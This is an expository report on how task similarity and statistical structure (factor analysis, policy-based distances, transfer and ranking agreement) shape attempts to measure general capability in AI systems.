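# Task similarity and the structure of capability in measuring general AI

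## Tasks, test scores and factors

An AI system is general to the extent that it can do many different kinds of task. To measure this, researchers have to decide which tasks count as different and how to combine the results, and they disagree about both. Some describe a system by a single general capability. Others report separate abilities modelled on human ones, compare the demands of each task with the system's level of ability, or try to measure breadth and speed of learning without any list of abilities. What someone means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as broadly capable as a person, depends a good deal on which of these approaches they have in mind. Most of the statistics used in the dispute come from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, where much the same dispute began more than a century ago.

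A small invented case shows why the grouping of tasks matters. Systems A and B attempt the same six tasks, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers | 60 | 100 |
| Algebra | 60 | 100 |
| Geometry | 60 | 100 |
| Translating a text | 60 | 20 |
| Summarising an article | 60 | 20 |
| Answering questions about a story | 60 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 60 |

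System A scores 60 on each of six tasks, while system B scores 100 on the three mathematics tasks and 20 on the three language tasks. Both average 60 when each task counts separately, though A may seem more general because it does moderately well on everything. Treating adding, algebra and geometry as one kind of work, with a single place in the average, lowers B's score to (100 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 40. Merging the three language tasks instead raises it to (100 + 100 + 100 + 20) / 4 = 80. Merging both groups brings B back to 60. A's average is 60 under every grouping because it scores the same on every task.

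The answer also depends on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50%, A can do six tasks and B can do three. At 90%, A can do none and B can still do three. So the question has no answer until someone has chosen the groups, the weights and the rule for combining scores.

### Score matrices and correlations

In this report, a *task* is a kind of problem with a rule for scoring success, such as adding two numbers or translating a text. An *item* is a single question or problem, such as "17 + 26" in the adding task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems, and it may cover one task or dozens. A *score matrix* is a table of many systems' results, with one row per system and one column per benchmark or item. In research on people, each row is a person and each column is a test.

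To average is to work along a row of this matrix. To correlate is to compare two columns. The correlation between two tests runs from −1 to 1, and it is high when the systems that do better than the rest on one test also do better than the rest on the other. For each system, take its deviation x from the mean of the first test and its deviation y from the mean of the second. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²).

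Suppose four systems score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on algebra and 20, 60, 40 and 80 on geometry. Both means are 50. The deviations are −30, −10, 10 and 30 for algebra and −30, 10, −10 and 30 for geometry. Their products add up to 900 − 100 − 100 + 900 = 1,600, and the squares add up to 2,000 for each subject. The correlation is therefore r = 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8. The two middle systems swap places, but systems that are good at one subject are generally good at the other.

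Only relative standing enters this number. If all four systems gained 15 points on geometry, the correlation would still be 0.8.

### Components and factors

Thirty tests give 435 pairwise correlations, too many to take in at once. Two methods can summarize them. Researchers often use the two almost interchangeably, and the results can look alike, but the methods are suited to different questions.

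Principal component analysis summarizes variance, or how much scores spread out. The researcher chooses weights for the tests so that the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible across systems. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone would increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until there are as many components as tests and no variance remains. The variance of a component is its *eigenvalue*. The procedure does not assume that the components exist outside the calculation.

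Factor analysis starts from a model of where the scores come from. A *factor* is an unobserved variable that the researcher infers from the correlations among test results. In the simplest version each score, once rescaled, is

score = loading × factor + remainder.

The *loading* is how strongly the test depends on the factor. The remainder is specific to that test and consists of any special skill it requires plus chance error. A *general factor* is one that every test in the set depends on. If the remainders are unrelated to one another, the model predicts that the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings.

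If three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8 and each is rescaled to a variance of 1, their total variance is 3. The first principal component weights the tests equally because their correlations are all the same. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 + 6(0.8) = 7.8, because each of the three pairs contributes its correlation twice. The squares of the component's weights must add up to 1, so its variance is a third of this, which is 2.6, or 1 + 2(0.8). This is the first eigenvalue, and it accounts for 87% of the total variance. The other two eigenvalues are 0.2 each.

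If a single factor is fitted to the same numbers, the loadings must multiply to 0.8 for every pair of tests, so each loading is √0.8, or about 0.89. The factor therefore accounts for 80% of the variance of each test, compared with 87% for the component. The component's figure is higher because it is a sum of actual scores, which include the remainders and their error. Of the component's variance of 2.6, 2.4 comes from the shared factor and 0.2 from the remainders.

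A figure like 87% also needs a baseline. Three uncorrelated tests would have eigenvalues of 1 each, so the first component would still explain 33% of the variance. For n tests that all correlate at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (n − 1)r, and its share of the variance falls towards r as the number of tests grows. A large percentage for a first component is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were included.

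### Spearman, Thurstone and Carroll

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman correlated school marks and sensory test results among English schoolchildren. At one preparatory school, he compared the boys' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their musical ability, and their skill at telling two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between music and pitch discrimination. Music correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination.

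When the results on all tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern the *positive manifold*. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* describes it as one of the best-established and most replicated findings in psychology.

Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all depend, to different degrees, on one "common fundamental Function". He estimated the ratio of this common part to the part specific to each activity as 99 to 1 in classics, 74 to 26 in mathematics, about even in music, and 19 to 81 in judging weights. Later researchers called the common factor *g*.

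Those precise ratios are somewhat suspect. Noisy measurement lowers correlations, and Spearman used his own formulas to correct for it. Among twenty-four children at a village school, ratings of intelligence and tests of sensory discrimination had an average correlation of 0.38. One of his formulas raised this to a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general discrimination, although a true correlation cannot exceed 1. He averaged it with lower values from a second formula, got 1.00, and inferred that the two were the same thing, but the positive correlations have held up much better than this inference.

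Spearman also found an exception to his law among similar tasks. Latin translation and Latin grammar correlated at 0.66, French prose and French dictation at 0.71, and the Latin studies with the French ones at 0.59. After correction, what the two Latin studies shared correlated at only 0.86 with what the two French studies shared. By his reckoning, 26% of what each pair had in common was unconnected with the other pair. His law therefore covered only activities that were "at all dissimilar", and he had no independent rule for deciding when two activities were dissimilar enough.

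Any four tests provide a simple check on whether a single factor suffices. They can be split into two pairs in three ways. If every correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings, then multiplying the two pairs' correlations must give the same result for each split, because each result is the product of the same four loadings. In Spearman's table, the four school subjects give 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47, which are as close as one could expect with a few dozen boys.

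The American psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *The Vectors of Mind* (1934) that larger and more varied sets of tests usually fail the check. Two tests may both depend on vocabulary, or on writing fast, beyond anything common to the whole set. Investigators who wanted a single factor could get one by throwing out the tests that did not fit. Thurstone instead dropped the limit of one factor and used the correlations in each study to determine how many common factors were needed. He divided a test's variance into parts due to the common factors (which he named the test's *communality*), an ability specific to the test, and chance. The smallest number of independent common factors that reproduces the correlations exactly is the rank of the correlation matrix when communalities replace the ones on its diagonal. In the example of three tests at 0.8, every entry becomes 0.8, so all the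 rows are identical, the rank is 1, and one factor is enough. Real correlations contain error, so in practice the rank equals the number of tests and the researcher has to judge how many factors to extract.

Thurstone thought the positive correlations between mental tests were enough to prove that a common factor of intelligence was a legitimate assumption, but he objected to treating that factor as uniquely defined. One can assemble several sets of tests, each with a single common factor of its own, and then find that a mixture of tests from all the sets needs more than one. He argued that there might be psychological grounds for choosing one of the original factors as the general one, but there are no statistical grounds. He compared this to describing a particle's motion with one arrow or with several along different axes. Both descriptions fit, and the choice between them is a matter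 of convenience.

By 1938 Thurstone had proposed seven primary abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and inductive reasoning. These turned out to correlate with one another, so a general factor reappeared one level up, and Thurstone came to allow correlated factors. His worry that the general factor's definition shifts with the choice of tests also now seems somewhat less serious for people. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, when a large sample takes two diverse sets of tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly and rank individuals in much the same order. This result depends on the tests being diverse, so it may not hold for a set made up mostly of, say, mathematics problems.

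The American psychologist John Carroll combined the two pictures. In 1993, as *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* recounts, he published a synthesis of hundreds of data sets on the structure of intelligence and arranged the abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains many narrow abilities, such as visual memory and spatial scanning. The middle level contains fewer, broader abilities, including visual processing, reasoning on unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, memory and speed. The top level is *g*. Psychologists now usually merge this scheme with the closely related work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn as *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory*, or CHC theory, which some tests of AI systems follow.

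Although CHC theory carries both their names, Horn and Carroll disagreed about its top level, the general factor *g*. McGrew (2023), who worked with both men, recalls in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that a test author proposed the label in 1999 for practical reasons, and that neither man had agreed to combine the theories. Their theories shared most of the broad abilities. Horn regarded *g* as a statistical abstraction and wanted a model with only correlated broad abilities. Carroll thought *g* might reflect something biological, though he granted that it could be a mathematical artifact. McGrew prefers the plural term "CHC theories".

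McGrew also completed an analysis, begun with Carroll in 2003, of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. He used a bifactor model, in which a test depends on a general factor and also on a narrower factor independent of it. The resulting model had one general factor and ten broad ones. Every test loaded on the general factor, some heavily and others only weakly, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86. McGrew takes this as support for Carroll. Critics have called this kind of evidence circular, since the publishers designed successive editions of the test battery around the Cattell-Horn abilities and then cited its data as evidence for the theory. McGrew replies that other batteries have since shown a similar structure, which answers much of the complaint about the broad abilities. But a good fit does not settle whether the general factor stands for anything real.

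### What a general factor describes

Psychologists usually attribute 40 to 50% of the variance in a set of mental tests to *g*; *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the range at 40 to 60%. For example, if ten tests all correlated with each other at 0.4, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 9(0.4) = 4.6, or 46% of the total variance.

The variance here is variance among people, so the figure does not mean that nearly half of any one person's abilities are a single ability. *Binet's Error* explains that someone better than average on one measure will in all likelihood be better than average on the others too. The article treats what makes one item harder than another as a separate question about mental processes, which correlations among people do not answer.

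The size of a general factor does not show how many abilities a population has. Factor analysis misses abilities that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly every adult can recognise a familiar face, and if all the adults in a sample scored 100% on a test of this, their scores would have no variance and so could not correlate with other scores or load on *g*. A machine that could not recognise familiar faces would still lack an ability that people have. Conversely, if a population of creatures could do just three things, and those who were better at one were reliably better at the other two, the first component could account for 87% of the variance in their scores.

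The percentage also does not show that *g* is a cause. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, the most common interpretation is that *g* reflects a real attribute that produces performance on the tests. Another interpretation treats *g* as a consequence of performance, a summary of scores that correlate for some other reason, and there are several competing explanations of why they correlate.

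All of this applies to AI systems too, with the added difficulty that someone has to choose the sample of systems. In the earlier example, four systems' algebra and geometry scores correlate at 0.8. Without the weakest and strongest systems, the remaining two have scores of 40 and 60 on algebra and 60 and 40 on geometry, and the correlation is −1. This case is extreme, because any two systems that differ on both tests give a correlation of 1 or −1. But correlations generally tend to be higher in a sample that runs from very weak to very strong systems than in a sample of systems with similar abilities, even if no system changes. Statisticians can call such a measure *population-dependent*. Systems A and B alone would give a correlation of −1 between mathematics and language, and factor analysis of their scores could not show which system is more general.

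## What makes two tasks alike

Merging adding, algebra and geometry into one group lowered system B's average from 60 to 40, so anyone who merges them should have a reason. The natural reason is that the three tasks are alike, but any two tasks are alike in some ways and different in others. Adding and translating both turn one string of characters into another, while solving a geometry problem with a diagram does not. A marker can check answers in both adding and geometry against a key, but can rarely do so for a translation.

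### Similarity needs a choice of features

A 1969 argument by the physicist Satosi Watanabe implies that any two tasks share the same number of properties as any other two, if every possible set of tasks counts as a property. "Involves numbers" defines one such set, and so does an arbitrary list such as "is either adding or summarising". Given n tasks, there are 2ⁿ possible sets, because each task is either in a set or outside it. For any two tasks, 2ⁿ⁻² of these sets contain both, because each of the other n − 2 tasks can still be in or out.

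Four tasks, such as adding, algebra, translating and summarising, can form 16 sets, including the empty set. Adding and algebra occur together in four of them: the pair alone, the pair with translating, the pair with summarising, and all four tasks. Adding and translating also occur together in four, as does every other pair. This result is called the *ugly duckling theorem*, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

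The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made much the same counting argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) and added an objection that does not depend on counting. At an airport check-in, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. Goodman argued that people must select the relevant properties and weigh them against each other, and that both the selection and the weights can change quickly.

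These arguments rule out overall similarity based on counting shared properties with equal weight, but not similarity in a stated respect. If "involves numbers" and "involves prose" are the only properties that count, adding shares one property with algebra and none with translating, and the theorem no longer applies.

Some choices of properties for comparing tasks may be better than others. Some philosophers distinguish genuine similarities from contrived ones, and hold that blue really is more like purple than like yellow, even though one can invent many respects in which it is closer to yellow. Whether or not they are right, one can judge a choice of properties by how well it serves a purpose. Someone who groups tasks to predict how a system will do on an untried one can check the predictions, and grouping tasks by the first letter of their names would soon fail. So a measure of task similarity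 needs a purpose. Researchers have mostly looked for tasks that have the same solution, tasks where practice on one helps with the other, or tasks on which the same systems do well.

### Shared solutions

In *The Arrangement of Abilities*, José Hernández-Orallo (2017) compares tasks by the similarity between their acceptable policies instead of the correlation between the tasks, so the comparison needs no test results. A *policy* is the procedure an agent uses to solve a task. It is *acceptable* if its expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error the tester will tolerate.

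He compares policies because descriptions of tasks can be misleading. "Find the shortest route" and "find the shortest route that visits every city" differ by only a few words. A program can find the shortest route between two cities by working outwards from the start, finding the distance to each city in order from nearest to farthest, until it reaches the destination. On a map of 100 cities, this takes roughly 10,000 steps. The method fails when the route must visit every city, because the best next move depends on which cities remain. There are more than 10¹⁵⁵ possible tours of 100 cities, and no known method is guaranteed to find the shortest one quickly on every map.

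Tasks that look different can also have similar solutions. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) uses as its running example an experiment in the Florida Keys, in which researchers showed a dolphin called Talon two boards with different numbers of dots and rewarded him for choosing the board with fewer. A program can count the dots on a board by finding each one and adding one to a total. It can count the fish in a photograph of a shoal in the same way, apart from the step that finds each object, even though the photograph looks nothing like a board of dots.

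Putting a number on this requires a measure of how much two procedures have in common. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed machine. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a short program can print them in a loop. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record. Changing the machine or programming language changes K by at most a constant, which matters little unless the string is short.

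*Information distance* extends this to pairs. Let K(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that produces x given y as input. The distance between x and y is the larger of K(x | y) and K(y | x). When x and y are the written-out policies for two tasks, the distance is the length of the program needed to turn either policy into the other. If the pictures come with their objects marked, the policies for dots and for fish are identical and the distance is practically zero. If the objects are unmarked, the distance is about the length of the instructions for recognising a fish.

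No program can compute K for every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first whose K exceeds a million bits. But a program of little more than 10,000 bits would then have printed that string, so its K could not exceed a million, which is a contradiction. In practice, the obstacle is that some short programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. A researcher who finds a short program for a string knows that K is at most that program's length, but usually cannot be sure that no shorter program would work.

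Hernández-Orallo uses a stand-in from the Soviet-born computer scientist Leonid Levin, which also charges for running time:

Kt = length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs).

The logarithm comes from counting the steps in a search. Finding a program of L bits by trying programs from the shortest upwards means trying about 2ᴸ of them. If each gets S steps, the search takes 2ᴸ × S steps, and the logarithm of that is L + log₂ S. Once a solution with a Kt of 100 is known, a 90-bit program has to finish within 2¹⁰ steps to match it, so a researcher can cut off programs that would run for ever, and the search can stop. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* defines the difficulty of a task as the lowest Kt of any acceptable policy for it. Where chance affects the scores, the search also has to repeat each trial often enough to tell a good policy from a lucky one.

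Taking running time into account greatly changes how similar the two route tasks are. With unlimited time, one program can solve both by listing every route, discarding those that break the rule, and keeping the shortest of the rest. Only the rule differs, so the tasks are very similar by K alone. On a map of 100 cities, though, listing every route takes more than 2⁵⁰⁰ steps and so adds more than 500 to Kt, while the method of working outwards takes about 2¹³ steps and adds 13. The program for working outwards is longer, but its length stays the same as the map grows, while the time it saves increases. The two tasks therefore need different policies when time is counted. Hernández-Orallo notes the same shift for sudoku, where an exhaustive search has the lower K and an efficient solver has the lower Kt.

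He derives a distance between tasks from this difficulty. Write h(1) and h(2) for the difficulties of two tasks, and h(mix) for the difficulty of a mixed task in which a fair coin decides, on each trial, which of the two the agent gets. Then

d = 2h(mix) − h(1) − h(2).

If one policy solves both tasks, the mixture is no harder than either. If the solutions have nothing in common, a policy for the mixture has to contain both. Some invented difficulties show how this works out, leaving aside the cost of telling the tasks apart and assuming zero tolerance for error:

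| Case | h(1) | h(2) | h(mix) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy solves both tasks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The policies share 60 of their 100 bits | 100 | 100 | 140 | 80 |
| The policy for a hard task also solves an easy one | 100 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| The policies share nothing | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The distance is 80 in two different cases. In one, an agent that can do one task has to find 40 extra bits to do the other. In the other case, an agent that can do the hard task can already do the easy one. The formula combines differences in kind and in difficulty, so a single distance is hard to interpret.

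For the one-sided case, Hernández-Orallo says that one task *covers* another if finding a policy for a mixture of the two takes no more effort than finding one for the covering task alone. He splits addition into sums of the form 0 + x and all the rest. The rest cover 0 + x because their policy is a general method of adding, which also handles 0 + x. The reverse does not hold, because the policy for 0 + x is just to repeat x, which doesn't solve 7 + 5. He asks whether some tasks cover many others, which could provide a counterpart to *g* that does not depend on a sample of test-takers, but he leaves the question open.

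Whether two tasks are alike also depends on what counts as a solution. In the dot task, an agent that always picks the left board is right about half the time, so the task is trivial if the tester tolerates 50% errors. With enough tolerance, every task is trivial and they all look alike. At a moderate tolerance, an agent can solve the dot task without counting, by sampling points at random and comparing how much of each board is dark. Having too few items in a task causes a similar problem. If one task contains only 6 ÷ 3 and another only 1252 ÷ 626, an agent that always answers 2 gets a perfect score on both without doing any division.

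The biggest weakness is that nobody can write down the shortest or fastest policy for most of the tasks people care about, such as translating a novel. One can get around this by restricting the programs. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, did this for their *g-index*, a benchmark score for systems that write programs from instructions in English. Each program is a chain or network of ready-made blocks, which they call nodes. One node might open a browser tab and the next might save a file. To compare two programs, they find the largest part that both have in common and pair up its nodes. For each pair, w is the fraction of the nodes' settings that agree. The divergence between programs with m and n nodes is then

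Δ = 1 − (sum of w)² / (m × n),

which is 0 for identical programs and 1 for programs with nothing in common. If a program of 7 nodes is wholly contained in one of 10, the divergence is 1 − 49/70 = 0.30. In the comparison that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report, searching Google and searching Google with the results saved to a file were 0.297 apart. Searching Google and replying to a message on Telegram were 0.986 apart, while programs for the same kind of task differed by about 0.03 to 0.15.

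The *domain distance* of a new task is its divergence from the nearest task in a system's training set:

Ω(new task) = the smallest Δ between the new task's program and any training task's program.

A distance of 0 means the training set contained the solution. The distance is a computable version of AI researcher François Chollet's *generalization difficulty*, roughly how far a task lies from what the system has already encountered.

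The domain distance avoids uncomputable quantities, but it depends heavily on the library of nodes, much as similarity for Goodman depends on the choice of features. If the library has one node called "plan route" and another called "plan tour", the programs for the two route tasks have one node each, of different types, and the divergence is 1. If it has a single "plan journey" node with five settings, one of which is "visit every city", then w is 4/5 and the divergence is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Different programs can also solve the same task, so comparing programs can put a task at some distance from itself. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues limit this by restricting the nodes so that most tasks have one obvious program. That seems workable for office chores but much less so for summarising an article.

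### Transfer from one task to another

A teacher might call two tasks similar if practice on one helps with the other. *Transfer* is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another, and it can be positive or negative. Much of the work on measuring it comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The usual model of a task there is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier.

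*A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) sorts the many proposed distances between decision processes into two groups. *Performance-based* distances depend on what an agent learns. *Model-based* distances compare the parts of the two processes and need no training.

*Reuse gain* is the performance-based measure closest to the teacher's idea. One agent learns the target task from scratch, and a second learns it after learning the source task. The gain is how much better the second agent does, and a larger gain means the tasks are closer. It can be measured in several ways, since the second agent may start with a higher score, reach a good score sooner, or end with a higher score, but not necessarily all three.

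Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent needs 1,000 practice pictures to learn to count fish from scratch, but only 400 if it has already learned to count dots. It needs 200 pictures to learn to count dots from scratch, but only 20 if it has already learned to count fish. Learning dots first saves 600 pictures on fish, and learning fish first saves 180 on dots. These savings are 60% and 90% of the pictures needed from scratch. The help is therefore unequal on both measures, but learning dots first helps more in number of pictures, while learning fish first helps more in proportion.

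Part of this asymmetry has the same source as Hernández-Orallo's covering. An agent that has learned addition already knows 0 + x, but one that has learned only 0 + x still has to learn nearly all of addition. A distance in the strict mathematical sense has to be the same in both directions, but Visús and colleagues require only that the numbers rank candidate source tasks by how well they prepare an agent for a given target. This works for planning an agent's training, but someone grouping tasks also has to decide whether help in one direction is enough to put two tasks together.

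The gain also depends on the learner. An agent that memorises the right answer for each picture of dots gains nothing when it moves on to fish. One that learns to find objects and count them may need only to learn what a fish looks like. An agent that could already count both perfectly would show no gain in either direction, even though it might well solve both tasks the same way. Many current language models were trained on a large share of the text on the web, so it is hard to find one whose training data did not already include both tasks.

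Whether one task helps with another also depends on what the agent carries over. Visús and colleagues describe methods that pass on recorded experience and others that pass on the policy itself. An agent that has learned routes between cities can use its record of the distances to plan a tour, but if it instead keeps its policy of heading straight for a destination, it may skip most of the cities and do worse than an agent starting from scratch. The same two tasks would then show positive transfer with one method and negative transfer with the other. Visús and colleagues conclude that there is probably no single best measure for all transfer methods and problems.

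Model-based distances involve only the tasks, but they depend on how somebody writes the tasks down. One of the simpler ones averages the squared difference in reward between the two tasks over every state and action. Another, called *compliance*, is the probability that experience from the target task could have come from the source task. On a map of 20 cities, driving from one city to the next has the same result in both route tasks, so a comparison of the moves alone gives a distance of zero. To plan a tour, though, an agent also has to know which cities it has already visited, and a proper decision process has to include this in the state. The simple route task has 20 states, one for each city. The tour has 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, because each of the other 19 cities may or may not have been visited. A comparison of states therefore makes the two tasks look very different.

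Visús and colleagues regard the gain measured after a complete transfer experiment as the best measure of similarity, but it comes too late to help choose what to train on. A model-based distance is available before the experiment, but they know of no guarantee that the nearest task is near enough to help. Other methods fall between these two. They try out several old policies for a few rounds while the agent learns the new task, then rely more on whichever earns the most reward.

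### Agreement in results

The third approach compares tasks by which systems do well on them, without considering solutions or training. In *Vygotsky Distance*, Surkov and Yamshchikov (2024) call two tasks close if systems rank in nearly the same order on both. The measure is named after the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a child's development by what the child could do alone and with help, and it likewise defines similarity through the learners.

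The distance is based on the number of pairs of systems that the two tasks rank in opposite orders. This count can be scaled to run from 0 to 1 by dividing it by the total number of pairs, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n systems. Identical rankings then give 0 and exactly reversed rankings give 1. In the earlier example of algebra and geometry, the rankings of four systems had a correlation of 0.8. Only the middle two systems swapped places, which is one pair out of six, so the distance is 1/6, or about 0.17.

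Here are some invented scores for the four tasks about routes and counting:

| System | Shortest route | Shortest tour | Counting dots | Counting fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 90 | 30 | 95 | 90 |
| X | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| Y | 70 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| Z | 60 | 20 | 40 | 35 |

The four systems rank W, X, Y, Z on shortest routes and X, Y, W, Z on shortest tours. The pairs W–X and W–Y change order and the other four do not, so the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. Only X and Y change places between counting dots and counting fish, so that distance is 1/6, or 0.17. These distances fit the analysis of solutions, since the counting tasks are closer to each other than the route tasks are. But the systems rank identically on shortest routes and counting dots, so the distance between those tasks is 0, even though no one would solve them in the same way. The rankings might agree because W had more training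 than X on everything, and X more than Y.

Like a correlation, the distance also depends on which systems are in the sample. Without W, the remaining three systems have the same order on both route tasks, and the distance falls from 0.33 to 0.

Surkov and Yamshchikov prove that their measure is a distance in the strict mathematical sense. The number of reversed pairs equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Going through a third ranking cannot take fewer swaps than going directly, so the distance between two tasks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The proof assumes that there are no ties and that no two tasks rank the systems identically, though shortest routes and counting dots do here.

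Surkov and Yamshchikov applied the measure to published results for 193 models on GLUE, a once-standard benchmark of English language tasks. Several tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another were close together, as expected, but another task of that kind, Recognizing Textual Entailment, was far from the group. Some of these inference tasks were further from each other than from a task that involves judging whether a text is positive or negative. The task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical was only 0.11 from one of the inference tasks. Surkov and Yamshchikov suggest that the tasks may differ in ways people do not notice. They may be right, but a small or noisy test set can also shift a ranking, and the distances alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

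If some tasks rank models in nearly the same order, a benchmark may not need all of them. In one study, the best prediction method used at most 40% of the tasks in each benchmark and could tell which of two models would have the higher average on the remaining tasks about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The split of tasks used for each benchmark was the one that gave the best predictions, so the 80% figure is probably optimistic for a split chosen in advance. This is still reasonable evidence that the tasks gave overlapping results for models from before 2024. It does not show that the omitted tasks measured the same ability, since models that differ mainly in overall strength would produce the same pattern.

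Results of this kind cannot show how similar two tasks are when every system passes both. Suppose that W, X, Y and Z all improve to 100 on shortest routes and on shortest tours. The scores then have no variance, as on the test of familiar faces that every adult passes, so the correlation is undefined. No pair of systems changes order, so counting reversals gives a Vygotsky distance of 0, as though the tasks were identical, although strictly the definition does not cover ties.

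A different measure gives the opposite reading. *Learning Embeddings for Sequential Tasks Using Population of Agents* (2023) estimates similarity by running many agents on two tasks and calculating how much success or failure on one reduces the uncertainty about the other. If half the agents pass each task and they are the same half, the similarity is 1 bit, because the result on one task settles the result on the other. If passing one task makes no difference to the chance of passing the other, it is 0. When all the agents pass both tasks there is no uncertainty to reduce, so the similarity is again 0, as though the tasks were unrelated. (It is 1 bit, oddly enough, if the agents that pass one task are exactly those that fail the other.)

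So, depending on the formula, the same set of perfect scores gives complete similarity, no similarity or an undefined result. The results would be the same for dots and fish as for routes and tours, and only an analysis of the solutions would distinguish the two pairs of tasks. Near-perfect scores also cause problems. If four systems all score between 99.2 and 99.5 on two tasks, their order on each is mostly chance. Two random orders disagree on half the pairs of systems on average, so the distance would tend towards 0.5 whatever the tasks had in common.

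### Comparing systems that took different tests

All measures of task distance based on results require the same systems to attempt both tasks. In practice, different groups build systems for different purposes and test them on different tasks. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, doubted that a standard set of tests could solve this problem. The set would have to suit every system and distinguish between any two, it would go out of date as systems improved, and developers could build systems that specialized in passing it. Thórisson and colleagues proposed instead to describe tasks well enough to relate them to one another. Researchers could then use the known relation between two tasks to compare the results of systems that had each attempted a different one.

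Thórisson and colleagues wanted a *task theory* that would let researchers compare tasks, describe them at different levels of abstraction, estimate the time and energy they take, measure their complexity, break them into parts, and build new ones with a known degree of similarity to the old. They took aircraft design as their model. An engineer knows how wind speed, air pressure and runway length affect an aeroplane, and can change one at a time to see the effect. AI had nothing equivalent. Their theory would take account of the agent's body but not its mind, to avoid confusing features of the task with features of the learner. Transfer and agreement in results both depend on the learner, so neither would meet the condition of leaving out the agent's mind.

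They sketched such a theory for physical tasks. In their example, a vehicle has to travel 8 units of distance without friction, within 5 seconds and with 10 units of fuel. At full power the fuel runs out after 1 second, and the vehicle coasts to the target in 2.863 seconds. At a very low constant power it uses only about 1.5 units of fuel but takes 9.865 seconds and misses the deadline. A researcher can change the fuel or the time limit, or add wind and hills, and know exactly how the new task differs from the old. More generally, they proposed comparing the number of successful action sequences with the number of possible ones, under various limits on time and energy. The resulting figures would serve as a task's coordinates, which would make the distance between two tasks a physical quantity.

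Thórisson and colleagues said that such a theory did not yet exist and that researchers would have to build it piece by piece. In their sketch, they answer Goodman's question of which features count by choosing time, energy and other physical quantities. This suits driving better than summarising an article, where the energy a system uses does little to explain what makes the work hard. For tasks like summarising, researchers need some other description that does not depend on who attempts the task, such as ratings of how much of each ability an item demands.

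## The case for one general capability

People who think AI systems differ mainly in one general capability roughly expect systems that do better on one task to do better on nearly every other. If they are right, details such as whether a task involves algebra or translation matter much less. On their view, the two properties of a task worth measuring are its difficulty, or how capable a system must be to succeed at it, and its loading on general capability.

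Spearman concluded in *The Abilities of Man* (1927) that any two tests measure a person's *g* equally well if they correlate equally with it. He called this the *indifference of the indicator*. A tester could therefore replace vocabulary questions with number puzzles that correlate just as strongly with *g* and lose no accuracy.

The factor model shows how this works. Suppose that every test has the same loading λ and that the remainders are unrelated to one another. When someone adds up n tests, the general part accumulates while the remainders partly cancel out. The totals of two separate sets of n tests then correlate at

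r = nλ² / (nλ² + 1 − λ²).

If each test has a loading of 0.8, two single tests correlate at 0.64. Two sets of ten correlate at 6.4 / 6.76 = 0.95, even if they have no test in common, so it would hardly matter which ten a researcher used. With a loading of 0.5, two sets of ten correlate at only 0.77, and the choice would matter more.

The formula fails if the remainders are related. Ten mathematics tests share whatever is special to mathematics, so their total measures that as well as general capability. This would matter a great deal for system B, which scored 100 on mathematics and 20 on language. Someone who believes in one general capability can accept that such systems exist, but has to claim they are rare. If they are rare, merging or splitting groups of tasks will change the averages but have little effect on how the systems rank.

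Published benchmark scores offer some support for one general capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank systems and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so subject matter makes a fairly small difference.

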